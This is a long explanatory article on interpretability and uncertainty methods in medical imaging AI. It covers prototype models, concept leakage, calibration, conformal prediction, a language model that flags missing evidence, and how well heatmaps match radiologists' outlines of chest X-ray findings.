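Prototype models classify an image by comparing it with stored examples. ProtoPNet, a well-known design, stores small patches learned from training images, measures how closely parts of a new image resemble each patch, and adds up the weighted resemblances to get a score. Suppose part of a chest film has a resemblance of 0.8 to a patch from an enlarged heart and 0.3 to a patch from a normal heart. If the first patch has a weight of 2 and the second a weight of −1, the score for an enlarged heart is (2 × 0.8) − (1 × 0.3) = 1.3. The clinician can view each patch beside the matching part of the film and judge whether the comparison makes sense.

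A clinician can't see why the network rates two patches as similar. The network compares its internal numerical descriptions of them, so a high similarity score could come from the outline of the heart or from the brightness of the film.

Researchers at the Beckman Institute in Illinois built a model that decides from a visual map. In an example from the institute's *AI Model Maps Medical Diagnoses, Boosting Transparency in Healthcare*, three areas of the map have values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model adds them to get a score of 1. In *A Test Statistic Estimation-based Approach for Establishing Self-interpretable CNN-based Binary Classifiers*, Sengupta and Anastasio (2023) make this map by taking a trained black-box classifier, keeping the part that extracts features from the image, and training a new network to turn those features into a map whose pixels add up to the black box's score.

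The new model was as accurate as the black-box models on simulated mammograms (77.8%) and retinal scans (99.1%), and slightly less accurate on chest X-rays (83.0% against 83.3%).

The sum is exact, but a deep network produces the map, and its training fixes only the total. Countless million-pixel maps have the same total, so an exact sum does not guarantee that a bright pixel marks the place in the film that produced it. Sengupta and Anastasio say they have no theoretical guarantee that the map shows the features the classifier used, although in their tests it generally marked the abnormal region. When they retrained the map-producing network from different random starts, the maps were nearly identical for mammograms and retinal scans (a similarity of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match), but one pair of starts for the chest films gave only 0.85. The Beckman Institute says that doctors can easily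 follow the model's line of reasoning. This is true of the addition, but it has not been shown for the steps that produce the map.

### When a finding carries more than its name

Concept bottleneck models have a subtler weakness called concept leakage, in which a finding's score can carry information unrelated to the finding. Suppose a model scores "bone spur" from 0 to 1, and a radiologist would read both 0.90 and 0.99 as meaning that a spur is present. If patients from the surgical clinic usually have severe arthritis, the model could learn to give their films 0.99 and everyone else's 0.90, and its final stage could learn to treat the higher score as a sign of severity. The display would show a bone spur in both cases, but the prediction would depend partly on the clinic.

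In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) describe a more dangerous case. A model scores findings from a biopsy, such as the tumour's grade, and uses those scores to recommend cancer treatment. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the findings covers. Training can then produce a grade score that also carries information about spread. An oncologist who corrects the grade would unknowingly overwrite that information, and the recommendation could change for reasons unrelated to the grade.

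Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by asking how much a finding's score reveals about the diagnosis beyond what the true finding reveals:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y)).

CTL stands for concepts-task leakage. Here ĉᵢ is the model's score for finding i, cᵢ is the true finding and y is the true diagnosis. H(y) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis before anyone looks at the findings, and I is how much of that uncertainty a score or finding removes. If the true spur finding removes 30% of the uncertainty and the model's spur score removes 45%, the leakage is 0.15. A companion measure, interconcept leakage, compares how much information two scores give about each other with how much the two true findings give about each other.

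High accuracy does not rule out leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on computer-generated pictures of shapes, and both got essentially every finding and every answer right. When the researchers replaced the models' scores for the findings with the true values, one model did as well as a final stage trained on true values, while the other fell 67 percentage points short. Across their datasets, models with more measured leakage generally lost more accuracy in this test. The correlation was as high as 0.84 for artificial pictures but only 0.49 for photographs of skin lesions, the one medical dataset, so the leakage measure is a weaker guide where clinicians would need it.

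Another check gives the final stage only findings known to be irrelevant to the answer. If that stage still predicts well, the scores must be carrying information beyond those findings. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes and extends this check. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) proposes a further measure, tested mainly on synthetic data.

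A low leakage score does not establish that a model bases its decision on the findings it lists. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied leakage measures to four designs, training each once. An ordinary concept bottleneck model had a concepts-task leakage of 0.052, while one of the newer designs had 0.002. The newer design scored lower because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its findings, so a clinician who inspects those findings is not seeing the steps that led to the answer.

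Developers can prevent leakage by training the two stages separately and rounding every finding to yes or no before it reaches the final stage, so that 0.90 and 0.99 both become yes. The retinal system has some of this protection, because its map gives each point a single label and its segmentation network was trained on hand-drawn outlines, not to improve referrals. Joint training, which adjusts both stages together to improve the final answer, carries more risk. When Koh and colleagues gave the findings very little weight in joint training, correcting the findings made the knee predictions slightly worse.

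### Rudin's argument and the price of readability

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who helped develop ProtoPNet, made the best-known case for interpretable models in a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argued that a post hoc explanation that matched the black box on every input could replace it. Any explanation that doesn't match it is wrong for some inputs, and users can't tell which ones. She also disputed that interpretable models are less accurate. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well, so there is a good chance that at least one of them is interpretable. She proposed that nobody should deploy a black box for a high-stakes decision when an interpretable model performs as well.

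The retinal system and the knee radiograph models both support her claim about accuracy. In grading severity from knee radiographs, Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models had a typical error of 0.42 to 0.44, compared with 0.44 for the standard network. One bottleneck model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the standard network. But radiologists assign the severity grade by looking at the same findings that the bottleneck models use, so those findings were bound to contain most of the information the models needed.

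In other comparisons, inspectable models performed worse than standard ones. In a task with 200 species of bird, Koh and colleagues' standard network misidentified 17.5% of photographs, and their bottleneck models misidentified between 19.9% and 24.3%. Sengupta and Anastasio compared several inspectable designs at detecting enlarged hearts. ProtoPNet scored 75.3% and an older prototype model 73.5%, compared with 81.2% for the black box. The second study is weak evidence because its test set had only 200 films. The researchers were also promoting a rival method, and they left most of the competing models' settings as published.

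The objection hardest for Rudin's side to answer is that medicine often lacks a complete list of findings. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues that incomplete lists are normal and make some leakage necessary. He trained models to identify birds with only 22 named features. A model without leakage was right 47.6% of the time, while one that also received 500 unnamed numbers from the image was right 73.3% of the time. The second model recognised the named features almost as well, and its answers still improved when the experimenter corrected those features. For a typical species, about four of the model's five most heavily weighted inputs were the same as in the leak-free model. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that a partial explanation of an accurate model is better than a similar explanation of a poor one.

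His experiment created the gap by withholding features, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a readable model would lose for any particular disease. Parisini and colleagues also warn that some leaky designs respond well to corrections, so a good response cannot show that little has leaked. The reply doesn't refute Rudin's rule, which applies only where a readable model performs just as well.

The difficulty for a hospital is that the 500 unnamed numbers might capture an early sign of disease in a chest film that radiologists have never named, or a shortcut such as the bedside marker. A clinician looking at the named findings would see the same screen in either case. To find out, someone would have to run the model on films with the marker removed, or on films from a hospital that doesn't use one. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern but sets them aside as a problem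 of neural networks in general.

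## Showing uncertainty and checking that it is right

A model that relies on a bedside marker can give just as high a score as one that relies on the lung. Many tools therefore also display how far to trust a result, as a percentage, a list of possible diagnoses or a sentence. These displays can be wrong too, but statisticians can check many of them against what patients turned out to have.

### What the doubt is about

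A result may have low confidence because the patient's data are ambiguous, as when a blurred film fits both pneumonia and a collapsed lung, or because the model learned from too few similar patients. Fan (2025), in *Integrating Explainability and Uncertainty Estimation in Medical AI*, calls the first kind aleatory uncertainty and the second epistemic, and adds a third category for patients who differ markedly from those in the training data. Fan also points out that explanation methods usually don't indicate how reliable their explanations are.

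Developers can partly tell these kinds of uncertainty apart by training several copies of a network, as DeepMind did for retinal scans. In this invented example, five copies analyze three chest X-rays.

| Film | Five scores for pneumonia | Average | Five heatmaps | Main source of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 | 0.50 | Similar | Ambiguous film |
| B | 0.10, 0.20, 0.50, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.50 | Varied | Too little relevant training |
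| C | 0.80, 0.81, 0.82, 0.83, 0.84 | 0.82 | Five different regions | Unstable explanation |

A tool that displayed only the average would show 0.50 for both A and B. For film A, the clinician could order a CT scan. For film B, she would do better to ask a radiologist, because the tool is little help here. The score for film C may be sound, but she should ignore the heatmap. The electrocardiogram models described earlier had the same problem.

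As with the retinal maps, the copies can agree on a wrong answer, so some tools also measure how much a new film differs from the training data.

### Calibration

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines a score as calibrated if, at every value, it matches how often the finding is present. For example, 80% of the cases scored at 80% should have the condition. The radiograph tool in the constructed case was not calibrated, because only 71% of films scoring near 0.82 showed pneumonia.

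The next table gives invented results for 100 films from a better tool.

| Score shown | Films | With pneumonia | Patients under 65 | Patients 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 4 | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| 30% | 20 | 6 | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Total | 100 | 38 | 15 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

Across all 100 films, every score matches the observed frequency, but the scores are too high for younger patients and too low for older ones. Expected calibration error, a common summary, averages the gap between score and frequency, weighting each row by its number of films. Here it is zero overall and 8 percentage points within each age group, so someone who checked only the overall figure would miss the problem.

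Checking calibration takes far more than 20 films. Even if the true rate of pneumonia among films scored 80% were 80%, a sample of 20 would contain between 13 and 19 cases about 95% of the time, so it could not distinguish a true rate of 80% from one of 71%. A calibrated score can also be uninformative. If 38 of 100 patients had pneumonia, a tool that gave every patient a score of 38% would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding whom to treat.

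Moving a tool to a new hospital can ruin its calibration even if the films look the same. In the table, 16 of the 38 patients with pneumonia scored 80%, and so did 4 of the 62 without it. Suppose the tool gives that score to the same proportions of sick and healthy patients at a hospital where only 100 of every 1,000 patients have pneumonia. About 42 patients with pneumonia and 58 without it would then score 80%, when the correct figure for them would be 42%.

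Neural networks are often miscalibrated. Their last step usually rescales the raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1, but Hullman and colleagues note that nothing in this step makes the numbers match real frequencies. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) also describes miscalibration as a known problem, especially in deep learning. Developers can correct the scores using films they kept out of training, for instance by displaying 71% whenever the network gives 0.82. Scores can also be calibrated within many overlapping patient groups at once, but Hullman and colleagues consider the data requirements impractical when a tool has to choose among even a moderately large number of diagnoses.

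### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction gives a set of diagnoses that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time, instead of a single diagnosis with a percentage. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, stress that it works with any model and without assumptions about how the data are distributed. Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) used it to estimate diagnostic uncertainty in AI-assisted pathology.

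1. Set aside 99 past films with known diagnoses that played no part in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. Score each film by how badly the model did, using 1 minus the probability it gave to the true diagnosis. If a patient had pneumonia and the model gave pneumonia 0.82, the score is 0.18.
3. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest and take the 90th as the threshold.
4. For a new film, compute the same score for every possible diagnosis, and list those at or below the threshold.

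Suppose the 90th score is 0.90. For the woman with the cough, the tool gave pneumonia 0.82, partial collapse 0.11 and heart failure 0.04. Subtracting each from 1 gives scores of 0.18, 0.89 and 0.96. The tool lists pneumonia and partial collapse because their scores are below 0.90.

If the new patient resembles the 99 calibration patients, the score of her true diagnosis is equally likely to take any rank among all 100 scores, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score. This is why the 90th score is the threshold. In general, with n calibration cases and an allowed error rate α, the threshold is the score at rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives an equivalent formula. With only eight cases and a 90% target, the required rank would be nine, but there are only eight scores, so the tool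 would have to list every diagnosis.

The guarantee is P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α, where X is the new patient's data, Y is her true diagnosis and C(X) is the prediction set. The probability is an average over random draws of both the calibration cases and the new patient. The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new patient to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would not change how likely the data are.

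The guarantee does not mean that this woman's set has a 90% chance of being right. Her film may be unusually hard, and Hullman and colleagues note that no method can guarantee a rate for each individual without further assumptions about the data. They found medical papers that nevertheless describe the sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty.

The guarantee also allows the long-run rate at a particular hospital to differ from 90%, because that rate depends on the hospital's one set of calibration cases. With 99 cases, it would usually fall between about 83% and 95%. Four times as many cases would roughly halve that spread.

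An average of 90% can also hide a group that the tool serves badly. Suppose the sets contain the right diagnosis for 95% of standing patients but only 45% of bedside patients, who make up a tenth of the total. The overall rate is still 90%, but it would drop to 70% if bedside patients became half of the total. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) found that the standard method reached its overall target on MIMIC-IV, a large collection of American hospital records, but fell short in several clinically important groups. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026) addresses a similar failure on difficult cases and proposes choosing thresholds to keep coverage even across levels of uncertainty.

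The mix of diagnoses matters as much as the mix of patients. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that the guarantee failed when the kind of images stayed the same but how common each diagnosis was changed. It recommends reweighting the calibration cases to match the new hospital's diagnoses if its past records show what to expect. Reweighting would not correct for a new scanner that makes the images look different. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) gives similar warnings about subgroups and changed conditions.

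Even a valid set may leave a clinician unsure what to do. The set "pneumonia or partial collapse" doesn't show which is more likely, and a doctor deciding on antibiotics would act differently if the chance of collapse were 45% instead of 11%. Hullman and colleagues therefore see a clearer use for a calibrated probability, which a doctor can weigh against the harm of each possible mistake. A short set has the advantage of reminding her of a diagnosis she might have overlooked, but a tool that always listed every diagnosis would satisfy the guarantee without being useful.

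### A language model that reports missing evidence

Language models can express doubt, but they can also sound certain about wrong diagnoses, and even about images nobody gave them. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a system called ConfiDx to judge whether a patient's notes met the published criteria for a diagnosis and, if not, to name what was missing. This differs from asking a model to report its confidence.

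The researchers further trained four openly available language models, each with 70 billion parameters, on 17,057 hospital notes covering 12 diseases of the heart, liver and hormone system. Half of the notes contained enough evidence to meet the criteria. The researchers deleted some of the evidence from the other half, and medical experts checked that the deletions had not changed the diagnosis. In one example, the notes pointed to acute liver failure but did not rule out a history of cirrhosis. A sudden worsening of existing cirrhosis therefore remained possible, and the model named it as the alternative.

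On 4,874 other notes from the same hospital, the best original model recognised 5.7% of the incomplete ones, while the trained versions recognised between 59% and 66%. The trained versions gave only 21% to 25% of the correct explanations for the gaps in the notes, although the original models gave just 1.7% on average. The trained versions' recognition rate fell to an average of 50% on notes from another hospital system and 47% on diseases absent from training. For those diseases, they named the right diagnosis in fewer than 30% of cases.

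False alarms could be a bigger problem in practice than in this test, where half of the notes were incomplete. Judging from the published scores, about three-quarters of the best version's warnings were correct, and it wrongly flagged about one complete note in five. Zhou and colleagues cite a survey in which 13.6% of primary care visits lacked some clinical information. If the same share of notes were incomplete and the error rates stayed the same, the system would produce about 90 correct warnings and 170 false ones per 1,000 notes. Notes written under real uncertainty may also differ from notes with a result deleted, since a doctor who is unsure often writes differently from one who has already confirmed the diagnosis.

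Zhou and colleagues also compared ConfiDx with five larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, on two sets of published case reports. ConfiDx recognised incomplete evidence more accurately, scoring 80% to 90%, while the larger models scored 45% to 65% on one set. But the sets contained only 20 and 15 reports, and newer models have since replaced several of those tested.

In a further test, medical experts worked through 200 cases. They gave their diagnosis to ConfiDx and then reviewed its output. Unaided experts did better than ConfiDx alone on every task. With its help, two experts, from hepatology and emergency medicine, improved by 10.7% at recognising uncertainty and 26.3% at explaining it. Their diagnoses hardly became more accurate. The comparison doesn't separate the model's help from the benefit of looking at a case twice.

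A clinician can check a ConfiDx warning by looking in the patient's record for the evidence reported missing. The warning does not show how often the model is right, and confirming that the evidence is missing would not prove that its absence caused the warning.

### Explaining the uncertainty itself

Fan wants developers to combine the two kinds of output in what the paper calls explainable uncertainty estimation. A tool would report how uncertain its output is, where the uncertainty comes from and what the clinician might do about it. For the woman's film, it might flag the score as unreliable because the film is rotated, mark the affected part of the lung, and suggest another film. For a patient with a rare disease, it might recommend a specialist because the training data contained few similar cases.

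Fan argues that an explanation without an uncertainty estimate can seem more certain than it should, while a confidence figure alone doesn't show a clinician how to reduce the doubt. Wording also matters, because people interpret terms such as "likely" differently. The proposal also covers language models, which could mark uncertain phrases, link statements to sources, and pass doubtful answers to a human reviewer.

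This position paper reports no experiment showing that such displays help clinicians, and Fan acknowledges that researchers have no established way to evaluate them. Calibration error can show whether the stated uncertainty is accurate, but not whether the reason given for it is correct. "Uncertain because the film is rotated" is a claim about the system that needs its own test, such as straightening the image and seeing whether the five copies of the network then agree.

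### Telling people how well the system performs

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of showing people different information about an AI's reliability. The study recruited 272 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In a non-clinical task, participants read short descriptions of Californians, including age, education and job, and judged whether each person earned more than $80,000 a year.

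Each participant made 10 practice judgements and 40 that counted towards a cash bonus, and learned after each one whether it was correct. The AI was right for exactly 80% of the people described. To find its accuracy on similar cases, the researchers trained a second model, a decision tree, to group people by where the AI tended to make mistakes. The screen then showed how often the AI had been right for people in the same group.

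| What participants saw | Average correct |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| Its answer and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Its answer and a confidence score for that answer | 82.5% |
| Its answer, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working without the AI. Telling participants the AI's overall accuracy made no significant difference, probably because the same 80% appeared for every case and did not show which answers to doubt. The improvements were small, and anyone who followed the AI every time would have scored 80%. The researchers also recruited the group without AI separately, so participants were not randomly assigned to it.

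Both successful displays had a drawback. When the AI was wrong and the figure shown was high, participants were more likely to follow it than people who saw only its answer. Their odds of following it were about 2.8 times as high with a confidence score and 1.9 times as high with accuracy on similar cases, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong and the figure was low, participants were less likely to follow it than people who saw only its answer.

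*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026), written by the same four researchers and a colleague at a medical centre, uses the study to recommend designs for physicians. According to its abstract, showing the AI's accuracy on similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results don't support this, since that display made people more likely to accept such errors than seeing the answer alone did. The abstract also doesn't mention that the ordinary confidence score produced the highest average. It suggests that people learn when to trust a system through exposure rather than explanation, but the experiment could not test this because every group had the same amount of practice.

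A second experiment found a larger effect from misleading confidence. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues asked 184 adults to solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI, labelled high, medium or low confidence. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when right answers were labelled high confidence and wrong answers low, but by only 2 points when the labels were reversed. Participants often rejected correct advice that was labelled low confidence.

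Fregosi and colleagues call the fitting labels "calibrated" in a stricter sense than usual. A tool that is right for 80% of the answers it scores at 80% is perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense, even though the other 20% are confident errors. A hospital using such a tool should therefore expect less benefit than the 20 points in the experiment.

Neither study shows how physicians would respond. Behzad and colleagues chose incomes because judging them, unlike diagnosis, takes no specialist knowledge. A physician can examine the patient, order another test and draw on years of experience, and she rarely learns within seconds whether she was right. She would probably learn more from accuracy on similar patients than from one overall figure, but only an experiment with physicians could show that it improves their decisions. The designers would also have to decide which patients count as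 similar. For the woman with the cough, accuracy could differ between patients of her age and patients with rotated films, and a narrower group would have fewer past cases to support the figure on the screen.

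## Heatmaps compared with specialists' markings

Researchers usually evaluate a heatmap by asking specialists to outline the disease on the image and measuring how closely the heatmap matches the outline. They rely on specialists because no later test shows which areas the heatmap should have highlighted, whereas they can check a confidence score against patients' eventual diagnoses.

### Two measures of agreement

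A heatmap gives every pixel a value, so to compare it with a specialist's outline, researchers choose a threshold and treat the pixels above it as a region. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area inside both regions divided by the area inside at least one of them. It is 0 for regions that don't overlap and 1 for a perfect match. The other common measure, the hit rate, is the share of images in which the heatmap's hottest point falls inside the outline.

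Suppose a film is divided into 100 squares and a radiologist outlines an opacity that fills 12 of them. Three invented heatmaps would score as follows.

| Heatmap | Squares marked | Shared with the outline | IoU | Hottest square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | 12 | 9 | 9/15 = 0.60 | Outside: miss |
| Broad | 24 | 9 | 9/27 = 0.33 | Inside: hit |
| Very broad | 60 | 12 | 12/60 = 0.20 | Inside: hit |

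The tight heatmap has the best IoU but counts as a miss, while the very broad one counts as a hit despite marking more than half the film. A stricter threshold would shrink all three regions and change their IoU without changing the heatmaps.

A hit is also more likely when the outline is large. If the opacity filled 40 of 100 squares, a point chosen at random would land inside it 40% of the time. *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (2025) warns of this problem in Kvasir, a collection of images from inside the digestive tract, and therefore also reports intersection over union (IoU).

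### The chest radiograph benchmark

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) was the first study to measure heatmaps against a human benchmark on chest X-rays with many possible findings. Two radiologists outlined ten findings, including an enlarged heart, fluid around the lung, lung lesions, and support devices such as pacemakers and tubes, on 668 X-rays from 500 patients. Three other radiologists then independently outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. The researchers scored both the heatmaps and the second group of radiologists against the first group's outlines. Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging (AIMI) distributes the X-rays and outlines as CheXlocalize.

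The study tested Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Integrated Gradients, occlusion, Eigen-CAM, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. Eigen-CAM marks the strongest pattern in a network's last feature maps, regardless of the diagnosis. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation work backwards through the network, layer by layer, to assign contributions to the score.

Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the benchmark radiologists. On average, Grad-CAM's IoU was about a quarter lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate was nearly 30% lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where its IoU was about three-quarters lower. Heatmaps could also locate a finding poorly even when the model detected it well. The model recognised films with support devices almost perfectly (0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the heatmap's hottest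 point landed on the device only about 36% of the time.

The gap between Grad-CAM and radiologists was widest for small findings and complicated shapes. Grad-CAM's grid is coarse, so it tends to produce one smooth patch where a radiologist would trace an irregular edge or two separate areas.

The radiologists often disagreed with one another too. Even for an enlarged heart, the finding they agreed on most, the average IoU between the two groups was only 0.72. For consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material) and partial lung collapse, Grad-CAM's regions matched the reference better than the second group's outlines did.

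Heatmaps also matched the outlines better when the model was more confident, though the rank correlation across all findings was only about 0.29. Part of this correlation may come from the scoring, because the researchers treated a heatmap as blank if the model's probability fell below a cutoff. They found a link between confidence and hit rate in only four of the ten findings.

### Newer comparisons

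The 2022 benchmark tested convolutional networks, and its main comparison left out false alarms. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer, a newer design that splits the image into patches and relates them to one another. On 520 findings from the benchmark, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 57.5% for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists. The transformer's lower figure may be partly due to the heatmap method, because its Grad-CAM maps were often spread almost evenly over the film.

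Results also varied widely by finding. The convolutional network's heatmaps hit an enlarged heart 96% of the time at the hospital that supplied its training films, but hit thickening of the lung's lining 5% of the time on films from Vietnam.

A heatmap can also score well simply because a disease usually appears in the same place. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, tested this by drawing a box around each heatmap's main region and then moving the box without resizing it. A box passed if its IoU with the radiologist's box was at least 0.1, a lenient standard. Averaged over eight findings, Grad-CAM's boxes passed 53% of the time, and the best-placed moved boxes passed 36% of the time. Qiu set aside one finding, enlarged heart, because a box in a fixed position was enough to locate it. Grad-CAM clearly beat the moved boxes on four of the other seven.

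On the CheXlocalize chest X-rays, standard heatmaps beat the moved boxes on only two or three findings. The benchmark radiologists beat moved copies of their own boxes on four to seven findings, depending on the scoring rules, so the test was difficult but not impossible.

Figures from different papers are hard to compare because their scoring rules differ. Qiu found that boxes from class activation mapping, Grad-CAM's predecessor, were typically about six times as large as the radiologists' boxes. A box that large cannot have an IoU above 0.17, even if perfectly centred. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) also used CheXlocalize, but it chose each finding's threshold to maximise overlap with radiologists' outlines on a separate set of films. Its average IoU also included false alarms and missed findings.

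Some published scores are much higher than the benchmark's, but they come from easier or smaller tests. *Diagnosis and detection of pneumonia using weak-label based on X-ray images* reports an average IoU of 0.82 on just 20 films, higher than the radiologists achieved for any finding in the 2022 benchmark. *Explainable Deep Learning for COVID-19 and Pneumonia Classification in Chest X-ray Images* calculates IoU against the whole lung fields, so a heatmap that covered both lungs evenly would score well without locating the pneumonia.

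### What a poor match can mean

According to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*, heatmaps could help physicians see whether a model focuses on the same areas as they do. But comparing a heatmap with a specialist's outline tests both the model and the heatmap method, so either could be responsible for the result.

Suppose that in the constructed pneumonia case, the radiologist outlines the opacity in the lower right lung, but the heatmap is warmest over the bedside marker in the corner, so the IoU is 0. If the classifier used the marker, the heatmap is faithful and reveals a shortcut, so the developers should fix the classifier. If the classifier used the opacity, the heatmap is wrong, and a hospital that rejected the tool because of that error would lose a sound classifier. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that poor overlap cannot distinguish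 these cases or rule out that both the model and the heatmap are wrong.

Third, the classifier and the heatmap may both be sound, but the outline may leave out something the classifier legitimately uses. The classifier might compare the hazy area with the healthy left lung to correct for a dark or bright exposure. A faithful heatmap could then mark both lungs, and its IoU would fall because the radiologist had outlined only the disease.

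### What a good match can mean

Suppose the heatmap covers the opacity closely, with an IoU of 0.60. Radiologists would find it plausible, but the score of 0.82 could still have come from something other than the opacity, as the table shows.

| What produced the score | What the heatmap marks | Match with the outline |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | Opacity | Good |
| Electrode sticker lying over the opacity | The patch containing both | Good |
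| Bedside marker | Opacity | Good |
| Bedside marker | Bedside marker | None |
| Opacity | Bedside marker | None |

Even a faithful heatmap can mislead a radiologist when a heart monitor sticker lies over an opacity. If staff attach monitors mainly to sicker patients, the classifier may learn to raise the pneumonia score when it detects a sticker. The heatmap would then correctly mark the patch containing the sticker, but the radiologist may see the opacity there and assume that it raised the score. Removing only the sticker from the image and running the classifier again would show whether the score depended on it.

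Qiu's results show that a map can match radiologists' boxes even if it contains no information about the classifier. One map compared each patch of a film with the same patch in 1,000 other films and marked whatever looked unusual. It used neither the classifier nor any diagnostic labels, yet it passed the overlap test 50% of the time, compared with 48% for class activation mapping and 53% for Grad-CAM. A clinician who saw this map beside the classifier's score would learn nothing from it about how the classifier produced that score.

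Multiplying the unusual-patch map by the class activation map raised the pass rate to 60%. Qiu then compared the combined map and the class activation map with the results of occlusion tests on the classifier. The correlation was 0.15 for the combined map and 0.22 for the class activation map alone. The combined map was therefore better at locating disease but less faithful to the classifier. The gain in overlap disappeared under two other rules for drawing the boxes, but the loss of faithfulness appeared in all three network designs tested.

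Developers can also train a model to produce plausible heatmaps. For *CLARiTy* (2025), a radiologist listed the parts of the chest where each disease can occur, and the developers used those areas to constrain the heatmaps during training. The areas are broad, covering 26% of the film on average. Because of this training, a heatmap that highlights a plausible area is weak evidence that the model used a sign of disease there.

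### Whether a plausible heatmap predicts a correct answer

Chapagai and colleagues used films from the United States and Vietnam to test a version of the idea that a diagnosis is more likely to be right when the heatmap highlights a sensible place. They measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest by dividing the share of colour inside the chest by the share of the film that the chest occupies. If 90% of the colour fell in a chest that filled 60% of the film, the result would be 1.5.

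For the convolutional network, the typical value was about 1.6 for both correct findings and false alarms. The researchers then checked how often a correct finding scored higher than a false alarm, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

| Where the films came from | Heatmap concentration | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 48% | 65% |
| Stanford | 49% | 61% |
| Two hospitals in Hanoi | 62% | 69% |

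In Hanoi, 57% of the findings the network reported were false alarms. Keeping only the half it was most confident about reduced that share to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated heatmaps reduced it to 50%. At the training hospital, selecting by heatmap concentration raised the share slightly. Adding heatmap concentration to an error detector based on confidence did not meaningfully improve the detector at any site.

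The heatmap adds so little partly because of how it is calculated. In this type of convolutional network, the average of the values in the class activation map equals the raw score minus a constant. Grad-CAM displays the positive part of that map. A high score therefore always comes with strong values somewhere on the map, and for a false alarm, as for a correct detection, those values usually lie in the chest. Clinicians can therefore take less reassurance from the 2022 finding that confident predictions had better-placed heatmaps.

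The study's measure of plausibility was crude, because a heatmap can concentrate on the chest and still mark the wrong lung. A radiologist who knows where a disease usually appears might catch errors that this measure misses, but no radiologists took part.

In *Cross-modal triage network* (2026), experts graded 116 heatmaps from a system that sorts chest films by urgency and found 54% acceptable. They gave the lowest grade to 27%, mostly because the heatmaps marked pacemaker leads or other devices. In a separate audit of 100 cases, agreement between the system's severity ratings and a radiologist's was only 0.14, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The audits measured different things, but acceptable heatmaps did not guarantee reliable severity ratings.

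### Where the disease is and why the model reported it

A clinician who wants help finding a small nodule should use a model trained to locate nodules. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* describes the Vietnamese collection VinDr-CXR, in which 18,000 films have boxes marking 22 kinds of abnormality. Training a detector on such boxes corrects it whenever it draws a box in the wrong place or at the wrong size. An ordinary classifier learns only whether a film contains the finding, so training doesn't directly reward it for using the whole lesion. Arun and colleagues (2021) found that networks trained on locations outperformed all eight heatmap methods they tested.

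The classifier might need only the lower edge of a large mass to recognise it. A faithful heatmap would then mark that edge and have a low IoU, while a good detector would enclose the whole mass. The heatmap would be worse than the detector at locating the mass but better at explaining the classifier's output. Qiu likewise calls the combined map "a localizer, not an explanation of the model".

A hospital could run a detector beside the pneumonia classifier, and the box it draws might help the clinician find the opacity. But unlike DeepMind's retinal classifier, which uses its tissue map, the pneumonia classifier would not use the box, so the box could not explain the score.

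## Tests that change the image or the model

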